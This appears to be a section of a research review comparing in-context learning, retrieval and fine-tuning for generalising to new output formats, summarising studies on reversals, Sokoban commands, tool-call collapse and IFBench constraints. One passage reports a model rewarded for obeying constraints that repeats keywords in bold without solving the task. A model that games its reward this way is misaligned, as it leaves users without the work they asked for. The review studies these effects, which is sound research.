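A retrieval system has to select the right text before the model can use it in context, and the system can easily miss a document that matters only for its layout.

Suppose the question is "Angola is located in" and the system can fetch four documents. The similarity scores here are invented.

| Stored document | Instruction stored with it | Similarity | Fetched? |
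|---|---|---|---|
| Continents of Kenya and Peru | Learn the facts about continents | 0.71 | yes |
| Languages of African countries | Learn the facts about languages | 0.66 | yes |
| Countries where companies began | Learn the facts about countries | 0.58 | yes |
| Birthplaces of athletes | Learn the facts about cities | 0.49 | yes |
| Musicians and their instruments | Use this document's formatting in every answer | 0.18 | no |

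Only the document about musicians specifies the answer's format, but it doesn't mention Angola. If the format instruction had come with a document that mentions Angola, the search would probably have found both. Later questions on other subjects are the problem, because their answers must follow the format too.

The documents the search fetches can also mislead the model. Every document in the XML test has its own template, so a text about continents might contain `<data>` tags that the model is supposed to ignore. A developer can include standing instructions in every prompt to avoid relying on the search to select them.

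However, missed documents can't fully explain why retrieval failed on XML. Each test episode has only ten documents, so a random choice of four would include the right one 40% of the time. The fine-tuned retrieval system also used its trained formats perfectly, which would hardly have been possible if the search usually missed the document specifying them.

The in-context systems provide the clearest evidence because they involve no selection step. Even after fine-tuning, the in-context system used XML less than 5% of the time. Its prompt contained the right document and instruction, so it must have failed to use them properly.

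## Do in-context and retrieval methods generalise better than fine-tuning?

In-context and retrieval methods often generalise better than fine-tuning when a question requires using a fact in a new way and the prompt contains that fact. Without the right text in the prompt, they can do worse than fine-tuning, and in some comparisons with matched models and data, the approaches perform equally well. Most of the evidence concerns facts, labels and problem-solving, so it reveals little about output formats.

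### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt. They then tested it on conclusions that followed from the documents but did not appear in them. The documents used made-up words or people, so the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

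| Training material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities | Identify a celebrity from the description, when training always put that name first | In context nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with ten different openings | Choose the correct reversal ("glon are less dangerous than femp") | In context better, but by a smaller margin |
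| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Choose the valid conclusion | In context much better, fine-tuning above chance |
| 2,200 short documents about 110 invented categories | Reversals, two-step deductions, and inferences about categories with only one known fact | In context moderately better overall, with almost no advantage on the one-fact categories |

The celebrity test offered four names, so guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored near zero, so something pushed it away from the right answer. The training data also included a second group of celebrities, whose names sometimes came after the description. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to write in that position, regardless of the description. This resembles the format specialisation seen in mT5. Fine-tuning failed the test, but a bias this strong could hide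 whatever the model had learned about the reversed relation.

Fine-tuning got some reversals right when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can also connect eagles with birds through their wings. But in-context learning did much worse on the celebrities when the researchers replaced their names with nonsense words, and a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Long prompts also caused interference, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. The two methods therefore didn't always receive the same text, although many facts appeared in more than one document.

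In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues had models learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. In-context learning did better with few examples, but its score barely changed with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. They also found that adding the model's own in-context inferences to the training data often made fine-tuning outperform in-context learning, so fine-tuning's disadvantage doesn't reflect a fixed limit on what weights can store.

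The tests of facts compared the probabilities that the model gave to several possible answers, so they couldn't detect format errors.

### Information with no immediate use

A second paper from the same group, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), proposes a reason for these results. It takes the term "latent learning" from experiments on rats in the 1920s. Rats that explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty seemed to ignore the food and water, but went straight to the right place when they needed them later. The paper argues that training a model's weights rarely produces this kind of learning, because the model mainly learns what helps with the current task.

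Suppose a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle" and the question "Who did Plato teach?" It can then answer that question with or without the sentence in its prompt. It can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the sentence is in the prompt. Without the sentence, it usually fails, even though it has learned the fact and can reverse facts that are in its prompt. Retrieval should help because it puts the sentence in the prompt.

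To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch on several tasks. One task used 4,096 codes, each replacing 40 symbols with others. For some codes, the training data included the full definition but no examples of certain symbols being encoded. The models could recite these definitions, and could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, they scored close to zero on those symbols. Models with retrieval did very well on this test and on a similar test of reversals.

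However, an oracle supplied the retrieved text in all these experiments, meaning that the researchers used their knowledge of the task to make sure the model received at least one relevant document during both training and testing. They usually added random documents as distractors, for a total of three to seven documents. In one version of a maze task, they gave only relevant examples, which had to start at or near the model's own position. Lampinen and colleagues say they deliberately set aside the problem of finding the right memory, so their results show what retrieval could achieve with a search that works.

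Retrieving the right document wasn't always enough for the model to answer correctly. The training data for the reversal task normally included some documents that stated a fact and its reversal together, which gave the model practice at producing one from the other. When the researchers removed these documents, the retrieval model scored only about 12% on new reversals, and it scored about 6% on the code task when they removed the equivalent examples. Retrieval also helped less on a version of the invented categories whose training documents offered little practice of this kind. A model apparently has to learn how to use retrieved text, which may be one reason the XML document in the prompt helped Bennett and colleagues' systems so little.

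Both models in these experiments trained on the same material, and one also had retrieval. The experiments therefore don't compare retrieval with training either, but their results support combining the two.

The paper also discusses an apparent counterexample that is closer to output formats. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained models on separate statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that its maker is a company called Latent AI. When asked to reply as "Latent's AI", the models could answer in German. The language of an answer is part of its form, so a description in the training data can sometimes change the form of later answers without a reminder in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that associations between the words may explain this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low.

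### Comparisons that favour fine-tuning or find a tie

Several early studies reported that in-context learning coped better with unfamiliar data than fine-tuning, but most of them compared models of very different sizes. A typical study compared in-context learning in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with fine-tuning in a model with 350 million. In 2023, Mosbach and colleagues tested both methods on the same seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and gave each method 16 examples.

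The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The unfamiliar test was HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The dog chased the cat" has the same words as "The cat chased the dog", but neither follows from the other. For models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights, fine-tuning led by an average of 8 to 12 points, depending on the training data. The methods differed little at 30 billion weights or in the smaller models. Results also varied widely between different samples of 16 examples.

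So the supposed weakness of fine-tuning was at least partly a weakness of small models. These models are now old, so the experiment can't settle the question for current ones. It also compared only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so a model could not make a format error.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, examined why such comparisons reach different results. They found that studies favouring fine-tuning often used models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples, while studies favouring in-context learning typically fine-tuned too little, for instance with only one pass through the data. In their own comparison, they gave both methods the same data and used the best number of passes or repetitions for each.

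The researchers taught 18 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, artificial languages made of symbols such as digits. A grammar determines which strings are valid. For instance, a rule might let a placeholder become either "9 8 7" or "8 7". The models received up to 1,024 valid strings and no instructions. The test score is the chance that a model gives a random valid string a higher probability than a random string with a single error, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

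With enough examples, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more. With at most 32 examples, all that some prompts could hold, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Fine-tuning was better for most models when the test used the same grammar as the examples. When the test grammar differed by one to five rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both did well only on the closest grammar.

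In-context learning was also more sensitive to the symbols. It did worst when the language used tokens the model had barely seen in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same. For an invented notation with unusual symbols, examples in the prompt might therefore be less effective than fine-tuning on the notation.

The tie doesn't hold on every task. When Ghosh and colleagues used the same kind of sentence data as the OPT study, fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar data as well. They think the difference arises partly because natural-language datasets may already be in a model's pretraining data and don't clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar tasks.

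Fine-tuning also did better in a study that changed the prompt layout. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) tested how well three small GPT-2 models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. It compared a standard prompt, a question-and-answer prompt, and one with the labels "good" and "bad" instead of "positive" and "negative". With examples in the prompt, accuracy was similar for the first two layouts but dropped sharply for "good" and "bad". After fine-tuning on the standard layout, accuracy was high for all three.

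This result supports only limited conclusions. In a related test with five examples in the prompt, the three models scored between 48.5% and 53.5%, about what guessing would give. They couldn't do the task in context, so differences between layouts are hard to interpret. The fine-tuned models also seem to have worked as classifiers, which choose between two classes without writing a label. If so, they didn't need to write either word, and fine-tuning didn't teach them to write "good" instead of "positive".

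### When the system has to find the evidence

Retrieval with an oracle and with an ordinary search can give very different results. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested both on five models with about 4 or 8 billion weights, using 283 findings about cancer treatments. The findings date from 2025 onwards, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in pretraining. Each finding compares two treatments for a particular condition, and the researchers asked about it in five ways.

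This table shows the average percentage-point change in score after further training on the new findings and after adding a BM25 search. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words.

| Question | Form of the answer | Further training | BM25 retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original comparison | One of three labels | +49 | +11 |
| The same comparison in other words | One of three labels | +36 | about 0 |
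| The two treatments in reverse order | One of three labels | +19 | about 0 |
| An open request to compare the treatments | Free text | about 0 | about 0 |
| A request to recommend a treatment | Free text | about 0 | about 0 |

When the researchers put the correct evidence in the prompt, scores rose by about 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, so the open questions were not simply too hard for these models. On the open questions, in-context learning beat further training by at least 20 points, but only when the prompt was certain to contain the correct evidence.

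BM25 placed the right text among its top three results only about 40% of the time. If the right text adds 20 to 50 points, finding it 40% of the time should add roughly 8 to 20. The gain of 11 points on the original question fits that estimate, but the gains of about zero elsewhere do not. This may be partly because some questions give BM25 fewer useful terms to match. For example, the request for a recommendation names the condition but neither treatment. Thede and colleagues also found that the models had trouble using the evidence that the search did find. Letting a model plan its own searches made little difference.

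An in-context method that answers the original question well can still fail because of its lookup step. IKE, which finds a stored update and uses it in context without changing the weights, gained 51 points on the original question but lost 0.6 points when the wording changed. MEMOIR, an editing method with a separate memory, gained 60 points on the original question, 51 on reworded questions, 14 on reversed ones and none on the open questions. How far the new knowledge transferred depended on the particular system and would not have been predictable from a label such as "in-context".

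Retrieval systems retained earlier knowledge better than fine-tuned models. Further training on later findings lowered the models' scores on earlier ones by about 20 to 30 points, whereas the retrieval systems' scores hardly changed. However, retaining knowledge is separate from being able to use it in a new way.

A change of format can't explain the drop from 49 to 19 points in MedKIT, because the answer was still one of three labels. MedKIT also includes open questions with free-text answers, but these change the task as well as the form of the answer. GPT-4o graded the free-text answers on whether they agreed with the medical evidence, and it could also mark an answer to a label question correct if it was right but in the wrong form. The scores therefore measure whether the model used the finding rather than whether it followed a format.

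### How closely an example has to match

Even a perfect search can't help much if none of the stored examples is useful. Zhang and colleagues, whose five distances from a training example appeared earlier, measured how close an example has to be. They taught a 4-billion-weight model 64 programming problems and compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for programs that work. For in-context learning, they put the matching problem and its solution in the prompt. These are the shares of attempts that passed, with the two trained models chosen to do about equally well on the original problems:

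| Test problem | Untrained model | Matching example in prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, in Python | 26% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| The original, in C++ | 24% | 57% | 41% | 54% |
| The original, told as a new story | 29% | 63% | 31% | 38% |
| A different problem with the same kind of algorithm | 24% | 17% | 19% | 33% |
| An unrelated problem | 22% | 10% | 22% | 35% |

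In-context learning handled the new story far better than fine-tuning did. However, the prompt contained a working solution to the same underlying problem, so the model only had to recognise the similarity and adapt the solution. When the underlying problem was different, the model did worse with the example than without one. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, and it helped at every distance, so weight changes alone can't explain fine-tuning's poor results.

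An irrelevant example can lower the pass rate even on the original problems, from 26% for the untrained model to 21% with a random example in the prompt.

The researchers then replaced the oracle with practical searches. A language model that read all 64 problem statements found the right example every time in the first three tests, and performance was nearly as good as with the oracle. A text-similarity search did worse as the wording diverged. For the more distant problems, no search found the right example.

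Retrieval can't fully explain this last result, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a retrieval bottleneck. In the main experiment, the oracle supplied the intended example for problems with the same kind of algorithm, and the model still scored only 17%. Telling the model how the example related to the problem didn't help there, but it did help with closer problems. For the new stories, adding a plain outline of the algorithm and a note on the relationship raised the pass rate from 64.4% to 80.1%. So for near transfer, a prompt may need to explain how an example applies as well as include it.

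Of these studies, the C++ test comes closest to testing output format, because the problem stays the same but the answer has to use another syntax, which the model very probably knows from pretraining. On average, 17.6% of the fine-tuned model's programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on Python solutions had taught the model surface patterns that interfered with its C++. Still, fine-tuning raised the overall pass rate in C++ from 24% to 41%, so a good deal of what it taught carried over.

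### Average and situation-specific corrections

Weights may also store some kinds of lesson better than others. Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, studied this with a vision-language model that chose where to move a simulated robot arm so that it reached a cube. A teacher version of the model could retrieve written lessons from its past attempts, along with a picture from each attempt. Tu then used LoRA to train student models on the teacher's behaviour and tested them with and without the stored lessons.

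One student succeeded in 15 of 100 attempts on its own and in 49 when it could retrieve the lessons. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the retrieved material must account for the difference. In follow-up tests, the original model succeeded 48 times with the lessons and no student training.

Putting the lessons into the training data had no clear effect. A student trained to write out the gist of the lessons and the teacher's reasoning succeeded 26 times, and one trained only on the teacher's actions succeeded 25 times. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, because a difference under about 14 points would not have been statistically significant.

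The arm's first moves suggest that the students learned an average correction. The model without memory tended to aim too far in one direction, and the teacher's lessons corrected this. All four students, even the one trained only on actions, made a similar correction on average. With retrieval, the size of the move varied more between attempts and correlated with how far the arm needed to go. Tu interprets this to mean that training stored the average correction, while retrieval supplied one that suited each situation. This part of the analysis was exploratory. On a harder task, retrieval led by only 6 points, which was not significant.

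The distinction applies roughly to output formats as well. "Use JSON" is a constant preference, like the parameter *b* in the toy model of fine-tuning, while "use the format of the latest document" depends on the situation. But fine-tuning can also teach a model rules that depend on the situation, as it did in Bennett and colleagues' systems for the notations in their training data. Tu's result comes from one training method and 992 successful steps from one task, and every student wrote its actions in the same format.

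### Which conditions decide the answer

The case for learning facts in context is strongest when a question requires the model to reverse the facts, combine them or use them in an open-ended answer. Fine-tuning does as well or better when the model must learn a regular pattern that runs through many examples, such as a grammar or a way of classifying sentences. Learning one fixed format is probably a problem of this kind. Results on grammar don't show which method would be best for following whatever format a new document uses.

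A fair comparison also has to specify how the text gets into the prompt. An oracle supplies the correct text, so it tests only whether the model can use it, while an ordinary search also tests whether the right text is found. MedKIT shows that the ranking of methods can depend on this choice, because further training beat BM25 search on label questions but lost to oracle evidence on open ones. Oracle results may therefore not hold for a search that developers haven't tested on their own questions.

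Comparing the methods on the same data and model removes some misleading differences, but the better method still varies by model. In-context learning generalised better than fine-tuning in Gemini 1.5 Flash, but worse on some of the same tests in Flash-8B. Fine-tuning did better in mid-sized OPT models but had no clear lead in the largest. Results from models with a few billion parameters may therefore understate how well current models generalise in context.

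None of these studies tests whether a model adopts an unseen wrapper such as `<reply>` tags. This is how close each one comes:

| Study | What changes in the test | What it can reveal about output formats |
|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues, on reversals | Direction of a fact, or the inference required | Nothing direct, because the main tests only compare answer options |
| Lampinen and colleagues, on latent learning | The use made of stored information | Nothing direct, because the tasks have no separate format score |
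| Mosbach and colleagues | Sentences with misleading word overlap | Nothing, because the labels stay the same |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Rules of a grammar | Whether a model recognises a syntax, but not whether it chooses to write it |
| Raja and Vats | Prompt layout and label words | Very little, because the fine-tuned models probably wrote no labels |
| Thede and colleagues | Wording, direction and answer type | Whether knowledge survives a change of answer type |
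| Zhang and colleagues | Programming language, story or problem | Whether a model can switch to a familiar syntax on request |
| Tu | Starting positions of the arm and cube | Nothing, because the action format stays the same |

The C++ test gives some evidence that in-context learning transfers better, with a pass rate of 57% against 41% for fine-tuning. But the request named the language, and the prompt included a solution to translate. The XML test offered no such help, and in-context and retrieval systems almost never passed it.

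## Which changes to training help a model handle new formats?

Varying the training data is the best-supported change, but it mainly helps when the new format differs from the training formats in the same way that they differ from each other. For example, a model trained on many names for the same command can usually handle another name, but it may still fail on a new syntax.

### Varying the instructions

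In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,981 positions from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each position was paired with a correct next move, and every training prompt asked for the move as "Up", "Down", "Left" or "Right". Some test prompts gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. This is a small change of output format, because the correct move stays the same and only its name changes.

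Both models solved over 90% of puzzles with the original commands and none with the new names. In a follow-up test, the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words, and the models solved 93% and 90% of the puzzles. They could still solve the puzzles, but they did not use the list of commands in the prompt, which had been the same in every training example. Early in training, their answers had mostly used the commands in the prompt, so fine-tuning removed an ability they already had.

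Lin and colleagues then replaced the four commands in each training example with four random words and defined each word in the prompt. A fixed preference for "Up" no longer lowers the loss on such data, so the model has to use the definitions. They also tried adding the reasoning behind each move. They generated it with another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had trained on the game with reinforcement learning, and kept only the reasoning that led to a correct answer.

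These are the shares of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved:

| Training | Original commands | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Original commands, larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Moves only, varied commands | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| Reasoning and moves | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| Reasoning and moves, varied commands | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
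| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

Training on varied commands almost solved the problem with new command names, but it lowered performance on the original commands by 7 points and didn't help with harder puzzles. Training on worked reasoning helped with both the harder puzzles and the new names. It may help with new names because a model that reasons first can restate what each command means before it answers.

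The second task, General Points, is a card game in which the player combines four card values to make 24. In the training data, jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10. When they counted as 5 or 7 in the tests, Llama scored zero. Training with varied values raised those scores to 64% and 72%, but when the face cards counted as 12, a value above any in training, the model reached only 10%. Training with both varied values and worked reasoning raised that score to 90%. General Points requires the model to calculate with a new card value, whereas the first task only requires it to copy a new name for a move.

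Lin and colleagues also penalised changes to the models' weights, to keep the models from forgetting how to follow instructions. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of puzzles with new names, but its score with the original commands fell from 92% to 77%. The penalty limits this forgetting, but it also limits how much the model learns about the task.

The scores in the table are probably a little high, because the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average over all these tests, including the unfamiliar ones. A developer who doesn't know the future format can't choose a checkpoint that way. The layout around the answer also stayed the same, and the prompt always listed the new names, so success on these tests is closer to handling a new key than a new type of format.

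### Training on several answer types

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to answer types. They took 11,842 questions, each written in their four answer types, and fine-tuned GLM4-9B on different mixtures. They then counted how many held-out questions the model could solve in at least one type and how many it could solve in all four (pass^4).

| Training data | Solved in at least one type | Solved in all four |
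|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| A random 30% of questions in all four types, the rest multiple choice | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| A selected 30% in all four types, the rest multiple choice | 90.2% | 17.8% |
| Every question in all four types | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The multiple-choice data contained as many examples as the two 30% mixtures, so the three middle rows differ only in their mix of answer types. More multiple-choice training raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% but barely changed the share solved in all four types (12.09%, compared with 12.08%). The gain in the other rows must therefore come from the variety of answer types rather than extra training.

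Rewriting 30% of the questions recovered 65% to 75% of the gain from rewriting all of them, with less than half as much training data. These were the questions on which the untuned model's accuracy differed most between answer types. Choosing them this way worked slightly better than choosing 30% at random on GLM4-9B, but worse on Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 11.9% of questions in all four answer types with the selected questions and 13.0% with the random ones.

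Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. The number of questions a model solves in all four types can't exceed the number it solves in its worst type, fill-in-the-blank, where accuracy rose from 24.8% to 32.5%. The model also became more consistent, as the questions it solved in all four types rose from 49% to 60% of that maximum.

However, all four answer types were in the training data, so the experiment measures consistency across known formats, not transfer to new ones. To test transfer, the researchers could have trained on three types and tested on the fourth. They also tested on a separate benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which has unfamiliar questions in some of the same answer types. Accuracy on its open-ended questions rose only from 23.4% to 24.6%.

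Before fine-tuning, the larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four types, more than the 9-billion-parameter model did after its fullest training. Training GLM4-32B on all four types raised this to 31.1%.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many researchers believe this transfers better than supervised fine-tuning, largely because of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025).

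One of their tests closely resembles the Sokoban test with renamed moves. A model with 11 billion weights learned to navigate city streets using compass directions, such as "north", then had to use relative ones, such as "slightly left". Before training on compass directions, it chose the right action 80.8% of the time with relative ones. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. When the rule for face cards changed in General Points, reinforcement learning raised the score from 11.5% to 15.0% and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%.

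Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, so their comparison is not between reinforcement learning alone and fine-tuning alone. Without that fine-tuning, the model didn't produce its output in a stable format, and a scoring program has to parse an answer before it can reward it.

Lin and colleagues argue that fixed prompts caused most of the failure attributed to supervised fine-tuning. In their Sokoban tests, supervised fine-tuning with varied commands and worked reasoning did better than reinforcement learning in every column of the results table. But their reinforcement learning baseline was weak, at least for Llama, which solved only 43% of puzzles after that training even with the original commands. The worked reasoning also came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment is therefore stronger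 evidence that fixed prompts hurt transfer than that supervised fine-tuning works better than reinforcement learning.

Stopping too early can also make fine-tuning look worse. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B did worse than the untuned model on IFEval, the benchmark of instructions that a program can check. After eight passes it scored 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training. It scored 71.7% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning, and 52.8% after training on a different set of lower-quality solutions.

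Scores don't always recover with longer training. InternLM2.5-20B's score on IFEval was still down after eight passes, from 51.1% to 46.9%. In the toy model of fine-tuning, when every answer has the same format, longer training only strengthens the bias toward that format, so a developer can't rely on it to remove the bias.

Unequal data may explain another part of the gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. In a typical comparison, reinforcement learning uses eight attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning uses one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas. Fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning when it used one solution per problem, but about as well when it used the same total number of attempts, including about 98,000 wrong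 ones. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of attempts did better than reinforcement learning, although 90% of that mixture came from the model trained by reinforcement learning.

These benchmarks test reasoning in other areas, but format may have affected some of the scores. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, one of the fine-tuned models scored 1.1%, the untuned model 9.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 45.7%. Random guessing would score much higher than 1.1%, so the scoring program probably failed to find most of the fine-tuned model's answers. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore come from answers in a form the program could read.

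Reinforcement learning can work largely by teaching format. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correctly formatted mathematics, whether or not the answer was right. Its average score on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 36.6 to 51.6, compared with 53.0 when the reward required the right answer. The two rewards had almost the same effect for the first 15 steps, which produced about 85% of the improvement. Rewarding correct answers made more difference for a Llama model, whose score rose from 18.7 to 30.4 with the format reward and to 38.7 with the correctness reward.

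The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for fine-tuning, in which as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can therefore both raise scores by teaching a model how to present an answer. Neither fine-tuning on JSON alone nor reinforcement learning with a reward that accepts only JSON directly trains a model to preserve its ability to write XML.

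### When tool calls collapse

Tool use is a hard test of formatting because a small error can make a call unusable. A model marks its calls with control tokens, which open and close a call or end the model's turn. Hao and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to make tool calls and found that reinforcement learning could suddenly reduce their scores almost to zero.

The collapse happened in stages in the 1.5-billion-weight model:

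1. At first, it kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate.
2. Pieces of the tool-call markers then began to appear inside ordinary replies.
3. In the end, it often opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn, with nothing in between.

Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of a few control tokens so far that little was left for any others. Hao and colleagues tested the model in another call format to see whether it had also lost its ability to use tools. The earlier section on test design gave the results for supervised fine-tuning, and this table adds the other methods, with average scores for the same model. The first column uses a different benchmark from the other two, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

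| Training | Training benchmark and syntax | New tools, training syntax | New tools, new syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.8 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 17.3 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alternating with fine-tuning on failed questions | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, with written reflections on the model's attempts | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

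The reinforcement-learning model scored zero in the syntax used for training but nearly matched the untrained model in the new syntax. So it could still choose and use tools, and had lost only the ability to write calls in the training syntax. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored well on the training benchmark but zero in the new syntax.

The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 24.8 in the new syntax and the untrained model scored 26.0, so the 24.8 is not evidence of transfer. No trained model in the study beat the untrained one on the new tools in either syntax. A method can look robust to a new format because it has taught the model nothing that depends on the old format.

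Alternating the two kinds of training worked best on the training benchmark and prevented some of the damage elsewhere. Adding reflections, in which a language model described what went right and wrong in each attempt, helped further. The reflections may help because they teach the reasons for a call as well as its exact form. But the model still lost more than half of its original score in the new syntax. The experiment used only 300 training questions and tested one new syntax. Larger models with more varied training may behave differently.

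### Following constraints that training left out

Pyatkin and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer to new output requirements with IFBench, a benchmark of 58 kinds of constraint that are absent from IFEval and from their own training data. Some of these concern layout, such as filling in a fixed template, nesting brackets five levels deep or indenting each line more than the last. In mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval's 25 familiar kinds of constraint, but most scored below 50% on IFBench.

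The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model, Tülu 3, with reinforcement learning on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones. A program checked whether each answer obeyed its constraints and gave the reward. Scores rose for unseen constraints as well as trained ones:

| Constraints | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, in the training data | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench, unseen | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, layout and format only | 35.2 | 64.3 |
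| IFBench, rules about sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The gain on unseen constraints is too large to come from memorising the training constraints. *VerIF* (2025) reports a similar pattern after reinforcement learning on five types of constraint. Scores improved for most of the types in IFEval, including some not in the training data, although the trained types improved more.

Reinforcement learning may not be the main reason for the transfer, though. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and checks to compare it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning scored 9 to 10 points higher on the familiar constraints but only 1 to 3 points higher on the unseen ones.

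Variety within each constraint also mattered. A model trained with upper limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with upper limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained and tested on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. This agrees with the card game results, where varied values helped with 5 and 7 but hardly at all with 12.

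Rewarding a model for obeying constraints can also teach it to neglect the question. In one example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

Adding a reward for overall quality restored the AlpacaEval score to 31.6, but the model scored only 30 on IFBench, so most of the gain on unseen constraints was lost. The model with the combined reward trained for only 1,100 steps, which may explain some of the difference. Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss in instruction following slight, which is a fairer description of the IFEval result (86.1) than of the IFBench result.

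Each IFBench prompt describes its constraint in words, usually beside the task, so the model doesn't have to find a format in an earlier document or work out that it applies to a later question. Gains on IFBench therefore show that training can improve how well a model follows a new description, which is only part of what the XML test requires.

### Training on a model's own inferences

Lampinen and colleagues used in-context learning to improve the training data itself. If a model can draw a conclusion with the facts in its prompt but not after fine-tuning on them, it can write the conclusion down and then train on it. They produced extra data in two ways:

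- They gave the model one sentence and asked it to rephrase and reverse it. From "trillips are taller than zax", for instance, it should derive "zax are shorter than trillips".
- They gave it the whole training set and asked it to write out everything that followed from one document in combination with the others.

Fine-tuning on the original and extra data together raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity descriptions from near zero to about the level of in-context learning. It often did better than in-context learning on the invented categories, though categories with only one known fact remained difficult. The method also helped the smaller Gemini model.

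Training on the expanded documents worked better when the researchers split them into single sentences. In a full document, a restated fact is easy to predict from the earlier version, so it adds little to the loss and the model learns little from it. When the same sentence is a separate training example, the model has to recall the fact without seeing the earlier version.

When the researchers taught models the invented mathematical procedure from eight training examples, it helped to add a note before each answer identifying the type of problem. Notes placed after the answer did not help, so the notes probably worked mainly by guiding the model as it answered. Notes written by a language model instead of a program didn't help either, which suggests that the quality of the added text matters.

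None of these tests involved output formats, and the method would have to change to help with the XML test. Bennett and colleagues' in-context systems rarely used XML, so training on their answers would reinforce that mistake. A developer could instead explicitly ask the model for `<reply>` tags, then remove that request and train the model to give the same answer from the document and its original instruction. A program could create such examples for many notations.

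### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ in how much a developer has to know about the future format.

| Remedy | What the developer must know | What else it needs | Evidence on formats absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on every answer type that users will need | The formats themselves | Several versions of some questions | None, because the main tests use trained types |
| Vary the commands or constraints in training | What kind of thing may change | More varied data | Good for new command names, moderate for new constraints |
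| Add worked reasoning | Nothing about the format | A model that can already do the task | Good for some new command names |
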